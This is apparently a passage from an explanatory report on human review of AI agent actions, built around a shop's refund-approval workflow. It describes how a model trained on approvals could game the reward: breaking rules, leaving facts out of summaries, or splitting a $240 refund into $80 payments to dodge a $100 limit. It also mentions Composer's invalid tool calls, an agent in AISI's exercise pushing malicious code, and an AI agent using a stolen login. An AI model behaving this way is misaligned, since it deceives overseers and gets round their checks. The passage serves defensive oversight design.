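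Studies of public code projects differ on how often people review AI-assisted code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did show signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also studied open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review.

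### When approvals become rewards

A company that stores thousands of approvals may want to train its model on them. The model would then learn to produce what reviewers approve, including what they approve by mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands. If each approval earned a reward of +1 and each block −1, the dangerous commands would earn an average of +0.73.

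Beck and colleagues didn't train a model, but their results show which errors such a reward would discourage.

| Suggestion | Participants who accepted it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 18% | −0.64 |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 23% | −0.54 |
| Figure that broke the rules on what counts | 69% | +0.38 |
| A correct figure that looked wrong without specialist knowledge | 21% | −0.58 |

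Training on these rewards would discourage a model from mistyping figures. If leaving a figure out earned nothing, the model would score higher by breaking a rule than by saying that it didn't know the answer. In the last case, it would learn to avoid the correct figure.

The model could also influence what the reviewer sees. If the clerk relies on the model's summary, the model could make approval more likely by leaving out an earlier refund. It could also avoid the clerk entirely. If small payments get a reward of 0 and a declined request gets −1, the model can avoid the risk of being declined by splitting $240 into three payments of $80, much as Composer used invalid tool calls to avoid bad scores. The harness should therefore apply the $100 limit to the total for each order.

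It is safer to use the clerks' approval to determine whether a decision goes ahead, and to base the reward on other evidence, such as the payment ledger, later complaints and a sample of decisions that a second person checks with the full record and more time. The planted errors can also help, because they show which kinds of mistake the clerks usually miss and therefore which approvals to leave out.

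### Attacks on the reviewer

Adding a reviewer also gives attackers another target. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) starts from four requirements for effective oversight. Reviewers must understand the system and the effects of intervening, have the power to intervene, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly.

An attacker can undermine any of these. Tampering with the system can mislead reviewers about what it is doing, and overloading a network can stop them from intervening. Threats can take away reviewers' control over their own actions, and bribes can change their intentions. An attacker who steals a reviewer's login can act in that reviewer's name, and so could an AI agent that obtained it. Ditz and colleagues derived these threats from a general diagram of an oversight system, so their analysis doesn't show how often such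 attacks happen.

An attacker might find it easier to send the shop hundreds of plausible claims and hide a fraudulent one among them, so that it reaches a tired clerk. The shop could require two people to approve very large refunds, although the design in *Guarded Commits* currently covers only one decision-maker per gate. If no reviewer is available, payments that need approval should wait.

### Why keep a person in the workflow

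Given Anthropic's experiment, it would be reasonable to let a classifier approve routine commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Human reviewers can supply context that the workflow lacks. Users interrupted Claude Code most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In an order-handling workflow, a clerk may know that a courier's van caught fire on Tuesday, even though nobody has entered this in the order database.

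A person can also refuse, as the software maintainer did when an agent in AISI's exercise pushed to get malicious code accepted. An approval gate lets the clerk refuse before money leaves the shop.

Human review also provides accountability. A customer whose refund is declined can ask a named person to reconsider, and the shop can ask that person why they declined it. But it would be unfair to blame a clerk who had 46 seconds and a misleading summary. A record of what the clerk saw, like the one in *Guarded Commits*, helps the shop tell whether the clerk was careless or had no real chance of deciding well.

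Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. Lawmakers have postponed this requirement, along with others. It would apply to a workflow that assessed people's creditworthiness for loans.

A clerk who spends eight seconds on each decision and approves them all provides little oversight. Reviewers need few enough decisions to consider each one properly. If the larger retailer cut its monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% of good runs, daily reviewing time would fall from 91 hours to about 16, and three people could do the work.
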